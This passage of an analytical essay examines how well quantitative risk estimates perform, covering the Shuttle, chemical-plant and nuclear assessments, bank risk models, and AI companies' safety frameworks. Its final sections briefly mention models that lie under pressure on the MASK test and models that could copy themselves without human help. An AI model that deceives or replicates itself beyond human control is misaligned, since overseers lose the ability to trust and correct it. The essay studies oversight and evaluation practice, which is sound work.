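With only two losses, the 95% confidence range for the rate runs from roughly 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The risk also changed as NASA modified the Shuttle. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts estimated that the risk had fallen from about 1 in 10 on the earliest flights to about 1 in 90 on the latest. If they were right, the engineers who said 1 in 100 had also been much too optimistic about the flights of their own time, though far less so than the managers.

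Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes Feynman's conclusion that NASA's management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for internal or external consumption. Management's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure could reassure Congress and also make an engineer's worry about one faulty seal look out of proportion. The Shuttle is a weak test of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), since the dispute was mainly between two groups' judgements. But it shows that people who know the same machine can give estimates that differ a thousandfold, and that the estimate with more authority behind it can be the less accurate one.

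### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Having several teams assess the same plant separately shows how much a risk estimate depends on the team. The European Union paid for such an exercise between 1998 and 2001, described in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002). Seven teams from companies, universities and public bodies analysed a real ammonia store that fed a fertilizer factory. All seven had the same documents, could visit the site and could question its staff.

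Six of the teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen, and the seventh counted the barriers that would have to fail. Some of the frequency estimates differed by more than a factor of 10,000, partly because of misunderstandings. For one pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one team assumed it was used for 20 hours a year while others assumed it was used all year. The organizers therefore specified such details and asked for new estimates.

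| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | After the teams shared inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

For seven of the eleven accidents, including the pipe, the highest estimate was now at most about a hundred times the lowest. The gap remained very large for the truck's unloading arm because one team had split that accident into four causes, such as the truck moving unintentionally. Reference books gave a failure rate for only one cause, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses largely determined its estimate. That team may have been the most thorough of the six. But if two estimates differ by a factor of 14,000, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 118 or more.

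The teams also disagreed about what an accident would do. For a burst tank on a ship, their estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. They didn't know how much of the ammonia would dissolve in the water and how much would evaporate, and they assumed that anywhere from 8% to 60% would evaporate. For the big refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole tank vanished instantly, while others assumed that the steel broke but the concrete wall around it held.

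These differences would affect where people could live. A town might forbid housing wherever the yearly risk of death from the plant exceeds 1 in 100,000, the limit the Netherlands then used for existing plants. The average radius of the forbidden zone would range from 125 to 1,310 metres depending on which team the town hired, and the largest zone would cover about 110 times the area of the smallest.

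Lauridsen and colleagues also describe an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. Lewis and colleagues had found the same fault in Rasmussen's work. This pattern suggests that the error range in a single assessment mostly reflects the uncertainty its analysts thought to include, and leaves out what another competent team would have done differently.

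Analysts can test some parts of these calculations by releasing gas and measuring where it goes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2022) compared predictions from many models of gas dispersion with measured concentrations. Some agreed well, but the overall spread was between 10-fold and 100-fold.

There is much less evidence about complete assessments. In *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment*, Rae, McDermid and Alexander (2012) argue that logical reasoning supports people's faith in risk estimates but empirical evidence does not, and that the existing evidence shows human reasoning about risk to be highly unreliable. Defenders of the method often answer that bad assessments don't discredit good ones, which is fair if somebody can tell them apart beforehand. To help with this, *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, by Rae, Alexander and McDermid, proposes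 a "maturity model", a graded way of checking an assessment for known flaws. The safety consultant Keith Miller is more critical in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*. He thinks the method leaves so much to the analyst that it adds no real value, and would rely on well-reasoned arguments for safety instead.

### Finding weak points without a reliable total

An assessment can be useful even if its total is wrong, so Miller's conclusion goes too far. If every probability in it is ten times too low, the total is far too low, but the most dangerous path is still at the top of the list. Engineers can also use the assessment to estimate the effect of a change. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the nuclear industry, gives the example of an emergency pump found to have been broken for some time. In the invented reactor above, an engineer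 can set that pump's chance of failure to 1, and the calculated risk rises about fiftyfold. That increase is a good reason to repair the pump today, even if the figure of one in 50 million is wrong.

The best-documented case comes from the 1975 study. Reactor designers had prepared mainly for the sudden break of a very large pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks could matter more because they were more likely, and that human error and routine disturbances also contributed a lot to the risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings.

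Six months later, a routine disturbance shut down a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, much as a small broken pipe would. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Lewis's group had just shown that nobody could rely on the analysts' total, but the analysts had pointed to the right kind of accident, though they hadn't predicted this particular one. Their warning did little good because the regulator hadn't acted on it.

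Later assessments led to more action. They showed how dangerous it would be for a plant to lose all its electrical power, as happened at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues write that companies and regulators made major changes in response to early assessments, usually before an accident forced them to. The GAO, which audits for Congress, judged in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the NRC was making reasonable use of the method to find the largest risks and ways to reduce them.

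Rankings are not always reliable either. An error shared by every path leaves the order unchanged, but a path ranked at the bottom may belong at the top if analysts overlooked a common cause. In the ammonia exercise, all six teams that estimated probabilities initially ranked the bursting of a truck's tank as the least likely accident or tied for least likely, and Lauridsen and colleagues stress how well these teams agreed on the ranking. The seventh team, which counted barriers, ranked the same accident among the most likely. After the organizers fixed the inputs, one of the six teams raised its estimate so much that the accident became its fourth most likely of eleven.

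### Assessments that reassure

The 1975 study was used for more than finding weak points. According to Hendrie's statement, Lewis considered the summary with the meteor comparison a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, rather than a real summary. Lewis and colleagues noted that the public and policy makers read it far more widely than any other part.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls some official plans "fantasy documents". His examples include plans for cleaning up huge oil spills and for protecting the population in a nuclear war. The planners had almost no relevant experience, but their detailed plans made the dangers look controllable. Clarke argues that such plans often serve mainly as symbols that persuade people the experts are in charge.

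John Downer's *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) examines how nuclear risk assessments kept their credibility after the accident. Downer found that experts could defend the assessments by saying that the Japanese plant was different from others, that its operators had broken the rules, or that engineers had since corrected the faults. With enough such explanations, experts could avoid treating any accident as evidence against the method.

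The explanations may still be true, since plants differ and owners correct faults, as Siu and colleagues point out. But the people who offer them should also say what evidence would change their minds, so that others can test their claims. For example, an analyst could say in advance that two more accidents at modernized plants would refute the estimate.

A reassuring document can also contain honest analysis. Rasmussen's team gave politicians the comparison with meteors but also warned engineers about small leaks, and the NRC itself appointed the panel whose review exposed the weaknesses of the team's numbers. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell says that a risk analysis should rest on facts and be independent of the decision-maker's preferences. NASA's managers fell well short of this standard, while the NRC at least accepted and published the panel's criticism.

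Lewis and colleagues also said that analysts without enough data should still draw the trees, because these show how an accident could unfold. But the analysts should state the limits of what they know, and nobody should press them for more than an upper or lower bound on what they can't quantify.

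## Financial risk models that were useful without being accurate

Some financial risk models stayed in use for years after their users had noticed serious faults, because traders, accountants and regulators needed a figure they could all work with. This happened even though bad models should be easy to find and replace in banking, where a bank learns its gains and losses every day, while nuclear analysts may wait decades for an accident to compare with their estimates.

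In *The usefulness of inaccurate models*, Millo and MacKenzie argue that modern financial risk management succeeded mainly because it helped people communicate and organize their work, and less because its results were accurate. An earlier version of their study, *Building a Boundary Object* (2007), uses interviews and documents to trace how one formula spread through the first American exchange for share options.

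### How an options formula became a common language

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a certain date. For example, the right to buy a share for $105 in three months will be worth $15 if the share then costs $120, and nothing if the share costs less than $105. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a way to calculate what such a right is worth before that date. They worked out a mixture of shares and options that would carry no risk. That mixture has to earn the same as money in an interest-bearing account, which determines the option's price.

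The Chicago Board Options Exchange had opened a few weeks before. From 1975, Black sold weekly sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the floor to look for options priced too low or too high. Some veterans of the commodity markets thought this was cheating, or unmanly. At this stage, traders valued the sheets mainly for their accuracy, since a trader working alone had no use for a wrong price.

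By 1977 trading had grown by more than 500%, and some firms employed up to a dozen traders, who could easily undermine one another's deals. Their back offices began running the formula before the market opened and discussing a plan for the day. An enthusiastic young trader could cite the results to support a daring plan that a senior partner opposed. National firms had thousands of positions across four or five exchanges, so they asked what would happen to the whole portfolio if the market rose or fell by, say, 10%. Traders in different cities could then use the answer to coordinate.

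The clearinghouse, which pays if a buyer or seller of options can't, protects itself by collecting deposits, called margin. At first it charged a fixed rate, and traders complained because they often held options that offset one another's risks. In 1977 it switched to breaking each portfolio down into standard strategies and finding the breakdown with the lowest charge. A typical portfolio held 100 to 200 different options and stocks, and the computers had to finish overnight, so staff sometimes skipped the harder strategies. Traders then objected that they were paying for risks they didn't have, and the exchange often had to mediate.

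The clearinghouse eventually built a system like the ones the trading firms used, and set each trader's margin at the worst loss the system calculated. Traders wanted this figure so they could reduce the loss, and the clearinghouse wanted it to know how much to collect. They still disagreed about how risky particular positions were, but they now agreed on how to measure the risk, which made the disagreements easier to negotiate.

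Sociologists call something like this a boundary object, a thing that groups with different aims can all use although each understands it differently. To traders, risk meant prices moving against them. The clearinghouse worried about traders who couldn't pay, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, worried about brokers losing their customers' money.

### The crash of 1987

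On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by about a fifth. For several days the systems based on the formula miscalculated prices and volatility, which is how much prices move. A few screens showed a higher price for the right to buy a share than for the share itself, which makes no sense. The formula assumes that very large price movements are extremely rare, but movements that should have come once in a few decades came several times a day. Dozens of brokers went bankrupt.

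The SEC nevertheless approved a system of this kind, provisionally in 1994 and fully in 1997, for deciding how much capital brokers must set aside. In tests in 1990 and 1991, the system had predicted daily gains and losses better than the existing rules did, but markets were calm in those months. A former SEC attorney told Millo and MacKenzie that the model is "always wrong" because brokers need a lot of capital only in times of stress, and the model "will not give that stress capital."

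This was partly justified, because the capital rule existed to protect customers from their own broker's risky positions, and the SEC had never meant it to cover a collapse of the whole market. Nearly every firm also used a similar system already, and most of them resented the old rules. Millo and MacKenzie conclude that the SEC cared more about having a method everybody accepted than about one that would work in a crash. As evidence, they note that the clearinghouse developed a version in the early 1990s that allowed for more frequent extreme movements and used it for its own margins, but the SEC's capital rule still relied on the older version in late 2002.

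Still, accuracy seems to have mattered more than their conclusion suggests. The new system beat the old rules in a direct comparison on ordinary days, which are most days. A formula that was badly wrong every day would probably not have become a common language, because traders who relied on it would have kept losing money. Traders also made the formula more accurate by using it. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, explain that until the crash, traders bought options that looked cheap by the formula and sold those that looked expensive, which pushed market prices towards the calculated ones.

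### Value at risk and backtesting

The method of simulating a market movement and adding up the losses later became part of value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most that a portfolio is likely to lose over a set period. A bank has to choose the period and what counts as "likely". If it chooses one day and 99%, it should lose more than the VaR on only one day in a hundred.

Suppose a bank owns $100 million of shares, and their value has a daily volatility (standard deviation) of 1%. Suppose also that gains and losses average zero and follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which 1% of results are more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. The one-day 99% VaR is then:

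$100 million × 0.01 × 2.33 = $2.33 million

This figure doesn't show how large the loss will be on the hundredth day. If the bell curve is right, the average loss on such days is only about $2.7 million. A market fall like the one in October 1987 would cost the bank about $21 million, or 21 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the bell curve. In August 2007 Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, said the bank had seen movements of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. The economist John Kay replies that, under the bell curve, even a million years of daily results would have less than a one in a million chance of including such a day. The sensible conclusion is that Goldman's models were wrong.

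Banks check VaR by backtesting, which means comparing each day's result with the VaR calculated beforehand. With a 99% VaR and 250 trading days in a year, a bank should expect about 2.5 breaches, or days when it loses more than the VaR. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, tied banks' capital requirements to the number of breaches in a year. A bank with up to four faces no penalty. From five it may have to hold more capital, and at ten its supervisor normally presumes that the model is faulty.

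If breaches are independent and the model is right, a bank has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches in a year. If breaches are three times as common as the model predicts, the bank has about a 13% chance of four or fewer. One year is therefore enough to catch most models that are badly wrong about how often breaches happen.

But backtesting counts breaches without measuring their size. If the bank in the example loses $50 million on each of two days and nothing on the others, it passes even though it has lost everything it owned.

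### Identical portfolios and thousand-year losses

Two models can both pass a backtest and still disagree. The Basel Committee asked a group of large banks to run their models on identical hypothetical portfolios and published the results in 2013. The banks' figures differed considerably, as the teams' estimates for the ammonia store had. Some of the spread came from national supervisors' different requirements, and some came from the banks' own choices, such as how many years of past prices to use.

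A bank that uses data only from recent, calm years might estimate a daily volatility of 1%, while one that includes a crisis might estimate 2%. For the same $100 million of shares, the first estimate gives a VaR of $2.33 million and the second $4.65 million. If the next year is calm, both banks will probably pass their backtests, because the rule penalizes banks only for having too many breaches. The higher figure may be more useful if a crisis is coming, but no one can tell that from a calm year's results.

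Backtesting does not work for much rarer losses. Under rules the Basel Committee published in 2004, banks could use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational risk, which includes fraud, human error and computer failures. The models had to estimate the annual loss that a bank should exceed in only one year in 1,000. A bank would need 2,500 years of results to expect 2.5 breaches.

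As with reactors, a clean record is weak evidence that a bank's risk estimate is accurate. The chance of 20 years without a breach is 98% if the estimate is right, and still 82% if breaches are ten times as likely as estimated.

Banks can estimate the risk of very large losses by extrapolating from their many small losses and from other banks' data, but the estimate depends on the shape they assume for the part of the loss distribution where they have almost no data. VoxEU's *What are risk models good for?* argues that statistical models can help with everyday risks but are of little or no use for extreme ones.

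Practitioners already disagreed about how useful risk models were before the financial crisis. For *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Anette Mikes surveyed the chief risk officers of fifteen large banks in 2006 and 2007. All thought they could manage market risk with models, but only half thought quantitative models were essential for controlling operational risk. A quarter said complying with regulations was the main reason to measure operational risk.

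In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to stop letting banks use their own models to set capital for operational risk. It had found the models complex and hard to compare. It replaced them with a standard formula based on a bank's income and past losses. The formula may be no better at predicting a thousand-year loss, but a bank can't choose the assumptions that give it the lowest figure, and regulators can apply the same rule to every bank. This fits Porter's theory that outsiders who distrust experts' judgement demand fixed rules.

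### A model that its own makers criticized

The Gaussian copula is a better example than the options formula of a model that people used without believing in it. Before the financial crisis, banks used it to value collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are investments backed by a pool of loans or bonds and divided into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses and pays the highest return, while the top tranche loses money only if very many borrowers default.

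The value of the top tranche depends on whether borrowers tend to default together. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. The chance of that is less than one in a million if the defaults are independent, but one in 20 if the borrowers all default together or not at all. The Gaussian copula calculates the chance of a loss in cases between these extremes, using an assumed correlation for how closely the borrowers' fortunes are linked.

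MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, draw on 114 interviews, 29 of them with "quants", the people who build and run financial models. They interviewed eight of the quants before the crisis began in the summer of 2007, so those eight had no crisis to explain away. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the model, and four were critical. Three of the four critics had helped develop it, and one interviewee called it "fundamentally flawed". Even the young quant who came closest to defending the model admitted that it underestimated extreme events. The sample is very small, but these people knew the model well and had some reason to be proud of it.

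Their main complaint, which was easy to check, was that quants had to enter a different correlation for each tranche to reproduce market prices. The tranches were backed by the same pool of loans, so the correlation should have been the same for all of them.

Banks had no good alternative to their existing models until about 2005. Better models then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that had adopted one. Part of the reason was that the existing models helped traders communicate. Two traders negotiating a complicated deal could agree on a correlation of 12% in the evening, then work out the price the next morning even if the market had moved. This worked only if both used the same kind of model, and even then two banks' software could turn the same correlation into slightly different prices. For simpler products, traders went back to quoting prices.

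Bonuses were a stronger reason to use the standard model. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year investment for $100 million and the bank values it at $95 million. If the accountants accept that value, the bank can count the $5 million difference as profit immediately, and the trader's bonus for the year goes up. Otherwise the bank may have to spread the profit over ten years, and by then the trader will almost certainly have left. Accountants were much more likely to accept a value from the standard model. One quant said a model's most important role was as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

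The bank's risk controllers also used the standard model to judge whether a trader had protected a position against price changes. A quant with a better model would make different protective trades, which would look wrong to the controllers. Those trades could also lose money for years while everyone else kept setting prices with the old model, so the quant might be proved right only after leaving the bank.

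Every month, many banks sent their valuations of hypothetical CDOs to a service called Totem and learned how close they were to the average. A bank's finance department was satisfied if they were close. This comparison checks reliability but not validity, since the banks may all be using the same flawed model. JPMorgan's quants developed the standard version of the Gaussian copula, but the bank only began valuing its deals with that model about a year later, because everyone else was using it.

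The model deserves less blame for the crisis than the phrase "the formula that killed Wall Street" suggests. Departments that used it for company debt lost perhaps a billion dollars, which a global bank could survive. The ruinous losses were on CDOs built from mortgage securities, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion and the insurer AIG $33 billion. Most banks did little analysis of these CDOs themselves and relied on credit rating agencies.

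The rating agencies used models from the same family, but MacKenzie and Spears emphasize the inputs more than the models themselves. Standard & Poor's assumed that two securities backed by subprime mortgages were no more closely linked than two companies in the same industry. It and its rivals also estimated defaults using data from years when house prices were nearly always rising. Some sellers, far from trusting the model too much, understood it well enough to exploit it. They used software to find the highest-yielding, and so probably the riskiest, securities that would still get a top rating.

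### Banks that trusted their figures and banks that doubted them

Risk managers, unlike traders, are supposed to care whether a bank's figures are right. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, studied risk managers at seven banks. At four banks, they trusted their models and tried to measure as much as possible. At the other three, they used models but gave more weight to experience and discussion.

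Fraser Bank (a pseudonym) was one of the enthusiasts. It estimated the largest loss each of its businesses was likely to suffer in a year, called the figure "economic capital" and based pay partly on profits adjusted for it. In the mid-1990s the team that made the calculations decided that some businesses were riskier than their past losses suggested, and proposed a new method. This would have charged the fastest-growing business much more capital, and that business fought the proposal for two years. It argued that nobody else used such a method and accused the team's head of a personal vendetta. The head and the team eventually left the bank.

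The new head of economic capital was a physicist from the business that had won the fight. The physicist's team worked with a committee that included the most powerful businesses, and they arrived at a method about as sophisticated as the industry average. It raised capital charges for every business, but none radically, and everybody supported it. Mikes compares this to the politics of any other budget. In the terms used earlier, the bank settled the dispute without resolving it, since the agreement didn't depend on anyone finding out how risky the fastest-growing business was.

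Goethebank, another pseudonym, used similar calculations, but its managers treated them as signs of a trend. Risk committees in its insurance business spent 15 to 30 minutes on quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes on special topics that nobody could quantify. The director of operational risk saw no point in calculating a figure that would be "for sure completely wrong" when something happened.

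In 2002 the bank's economic capital team noticed a worsening trend in the insurance business's shareholdings, but managers acted only after losses had appeared in the accounts. They might have acted earlier if they had been less sceptical of the figures.

The enthusiasts' approach could also leave nobody responsible for important questions. Two of the four enthusiastic banks suffered significant losses in the financial crisis. At one of them, the director in charge of risk methods said it "wasn't a failure of models, it's just failure of creativity", and that suggesting different decisions to the board had not been part of the job. The bank's models covered ordinary conditions, and its risk staff considered anything more unusual to be the business managers' responsibility.

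A risk officer at one of the sceptical banks described refusing a loan to an American sugar company with excellent accounts, because its profits depended on government subsidies. The subsidies ended and the company failed. This is a good example of what a model can miss, but people tend to remember loans they were right to refuse. To know whether the officer's judgement outperformed the model, the bank would also have to count the refused companies that did well.

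Mikes's studies show that risk officers can have influence without a full set of models. In the survey of fifteen banks, eight chief risk officers were heavily involved in strategy, and only four of them relied on extensive modelling. The studies don't show which attitude leads to smaller losses, and the banks were in different businesses. The role of human judgement may be shrinking in some parts of finance. *Model Talk*, an interview study of firms that trade securities by algorithm, argues that complex machine-learning models are displacing it there.

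### JPMorgan's new model

A bank's VaR can fall because the bank has taken less risk or because it has changed the model. Suppose the traders in the earlier example have a VaR of $2.33 million and a limit of $2 million. They can get under the limit by selling about $14 million of shares. They can also persuade the bank to adopt a model that puts daily volatility at 0.5%, which cuts the VaR to about $1.2 million without any sales. The new model may be better, but the traders have a reason to push for it even if it is worse.

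JPMorgan Chase changed its VaR model before it took heavy losses on the "whale trades", high-risk derivatives trades that the London branch of its chief investment office made in the first quarter of 2012. Compliance Week put the loss at more than $6 billion. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's own task force blamed a series of operational errors in the new model for hiding the losses.

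That explanation is incomplete at best. VaR estimates what a portfolio might lose. Errors in it can hide a growing risk, but they don't explain why traders took the risk or why nobody stopped them. A bank also has an obvious interest in blaming a model. US Senate investigators spent nine months on the case and reviewed nearly 90,000 documents, including emails and transcripts of phone calls. They subtitled their report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), "A case history of derivatives risks and abuses", so they evidently didn't regard the case as only a technical failure.

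The options clearinghouse handled a change of model more carefully in the 1980s, when it ran its new margin system for a year before reporting to the committee that had to approve it. A bank could run its old and new VaR models side by side for some months and let someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the trades decide whether to switch. If the new model gives much lower figures, that person should find out why before anyone uses the extra room under the limit.

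### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies could use a risk score much as options traders used their pricing formula. When OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity, a safety researcher may take the rating as a warning, a product manager as a list of work to finish before launch, and a regulator as evidence that the company follows its own rules. The shared label can help them plan together even if they disagree about how dangerous the model is.

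The pressures that kept the Gaussian copula in use could also arise in AI. If every company relies on the same few tests, a safety team that prefers a better but unfamiliar one may struggle to persuade colleagues to use it, and similar results across companies may look like proof that the tests are valid. Like traders, people whose pay depends on a launch have a reason to prefer whichever method gives the lowest risk score.

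The biggest difference between trading risk models and AI risk scores is how often they can be checked against outcomes. A bank can compare its daily value-at-risk (VaR) estimates with about 250 results a year, while an AI company hopes never to have a catastrophe to compare with its score. Operational risk, which includes fraud and computer failures, is therefore a closer comparison than daily trading. Regulators stopped using banks' own models to set capital for operational risk, though banks still have to prevent such failures.

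The SEC's reason for accepting a flawed model doesn't apply to AI risk scores either. The SEC could tolerate a model that failed in a crash because its rule was about ordinary losses, and brokers' capital could at least compensate some customers. AI safety frameworks exist mainly for extreme cases, and money can't compensate people who have died. A score that is accurate about everyday misuse but wrong about catastrophes would therefore not serve the frameworks' main purpose.

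AI companies could still copy some of the checks. People constantly try to get round a model's safeguards, so a company could forecast each month how many attempts will succeed and compare that with the number it later discovers. The count would miss successful attempts that nobody noticed, but repeated bad forecasts would be a reason to trust the company's other safeguard figures less. Several companies could also have their testers assess the same AI model separately, as banks did with the Basel Committee's hypothetical portfolios. If one team rated the model "High" and another found nothing to worry about, the companies would learn that their ratings were unreliable without waiting for an accident.

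## Risk thresholds in AI company safety frameworks

Each AI company decides for itself when a model is too dangerous and writes that threshold into its safety framework, so two companies could get identical results from the same tests on the same model and still rate it differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework. Most of them describe an ability that would worry them, but hardly any say how much risk they would accept.

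### Limits on ability and limits on harm

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. For example, a company might refuse to release any model it thinks has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people.

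Road safety can use limits on both deaths and speed. A road authority might decide that a stretch of road should cause no more than one death every ten years, estimate that this requires a speed limit of 80 km/h, and ask the police to enforce it. The police can measure a passing car's speed, but they can't tell from one car whether the road is within its limit on deaths. The authority still needs the limit on deaths to judge whether 80 km/h is too fast.

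People can check in advance whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Colleagues who disagree sharply about the chance of a catastrophe may still agree on whether a model can break into a test network. But risk also depends on who can use the model. A model available only to forty vetted scientists is less dangerous than the same model offered as a free download, yet a threshold based only on capability applies equally to both.

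A risk threshold can account for who has access and how good the safeguards are. People can also compare it with risk limits accepted elsewhere, such as the Dutch limit for homes near chemical plants. But somebody has to estimate the probability, and such estimates for rare disasters in nuclear power and banking have a poor record.

In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes their proposal as one in which companies would use estimates of expected harm to help set their capability thresholds, but not to decide releases directly. This seems right, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten does less damage if people have months to argue about it than if it is used to approve a release within days. But the company also has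 to publish its risk threshold, or outsiders can't check whether the capability threshold follows from it.

### Five companies' criteria

The latest frameworks include OpenAI's (May 2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and one from Elon Musk's xAI (2026). The quotations below are typical of how the companies set thresholds and decide whether a model is acceptable.

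| Company | Words that set the line | How the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats | "holistic judgment" of all the evidence |
| Anthropic | ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use such weapons | the chief executive and one other officer judge a written risk assessment |
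| Google DeepMind | abilities that "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" without safeguards | tests, with "some level of subjective analysis" |
| Meta | the model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | two named officers assign a risk level, using tests that vary by model |
| xAI | risks "within acceptable levels" | "overall judgment" of all the evidence |

None of these criteria contains a number. The frameworks contain numbers elsewhere, but these mostly describe how bad an outcome would be, or how fast AI research would have to speed up, rather than how likely a disaster is.

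Some rules also depend on what competitors do. When a Google DeepMind model passes a misuse threshold, the company considers what other public models can already do. If those models are equally capable and poorly protected, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. That may be true of each release, but if every company reasons this way, the most careless one sets the standard for all of them.

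### OpenAI's measurable tiers

OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework uses the language of measurement throughout. OpenAI describes its tiers for cyberattacks as "measurable thresholds" that seek "to quantify model capabilities", and says that it estimates both the probability and severity of harm.

But OpenAI defines the tiers in words. A model reaches the second cyber tier if it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks in their attacks. One way to reach the third is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or attach a probability to any tier. It sets test scores in advance as warning signs, but doesn't include them in the tier descriptions.

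Defining the tiers in words is acceptable, because a phrase like "helps a novice make a known biological threat" describes the harm people fear, unlike a score of 60 out of 100 on a virology quiz. But calling these definitions quantification is a mistake, because readers may then trust the tiers in the way Porter thinks people trust impersonal rules, even though OpenAI's staff make the final decision using their own judgement.

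OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It used similar reasoning about Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This is a sensible rule for doubtful cases. It puts more of the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, and it doesn't require estimating a probability.

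The framework also gives OpenAI a second definition of disaster. Its older Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new one starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as California's law. The meaning of an OpenAI finding of no risk of "severe harm" therefore depends on which document the company was using.

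### The cut-offs that xAI dropped

Until 2026, xAI had the most plainly numeric rules of the five. Its December 2025 framework (xAI, 2025) allowed a model to be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie.

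A colleague or regulator could check these rules, but they aren't necessarily good measures of danger. Suppose a model fails because it answers 8 of 100 forbidden questions. If testers add 100 questions so crude that the model refuses them all, its rate falls from 8% to 4% and it passes, though it is no less dangerous. The cut-off is meaningful only if the questions stay fixed and resemble what a real attacker would ask.

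The MASK condition was worse, because a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post about an earlier version of the framework, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger of a model turning against people. xAI also didn't always apply the condition strictly. When it released a model for programmers, it dismissed concern about the MASK results because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The same post pointed out that the framework contained no such exception.

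In June 2026, xAI published a new framework that dropped both cut-offs without giving a reason. The company now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm with "state-of-the-art" methods and to make its final decision by overall judgement. Some sentences also appear in OpenAI's framework from the month before, including a promise to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". xAI has no list of tiers to review, although OpenAI does.

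That looks like the decoupling of procedure from practice that sociologists describe, though a badly drafted document doesn't prove that the testing is bad. xAI says it evaluates models before every public release, but it promises a full risk assessment only once a year, with smaller ones as needed. The company, which took the name SpaceXAI in July, released a flagship model in August, only a month after the previous one, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). At that pace, most new models could be released between full assessments.

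### Anthropic's move from cut-offs to arguments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its approach over several years and explained itself more fully. Under its first policy, from September 2023, the company specified tests in advance, ran them every three months and tried to leave a safety margin large enough for a sixfold increase in scale. If a model could survive and copy itself without human help, stronger safeguards would automatically apply.

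In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed the ways it had fallen short of these rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the specified tests without changing the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as allowing several attempts. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin.

The company then loosened most of the rules concerned. It extended the interval to six months, dropped the fixed margin and replaced the specified tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. A model's ability to copy itself became a "checkpoint" that led to more testing. Anthropic gave plausible reasons: staff had been rushing the tests to meet the deadline, the best tests kept changing, and nobody knew how to calculate the right margin. But outsiders can't easily tell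 whether a company has changed its rules because it learned something or because it failed to meet them, and both may have been true of Anthropic. The old numbers had at least made failures visible, since a test due "when appropriate" can't be shown to be three days late.

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3, on 24 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic thinks developers should make a "strong argument" that, for instance, small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. The new version drops the preset lists of safeguards for future models, which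 Anthropic had called AI Safety Levels.

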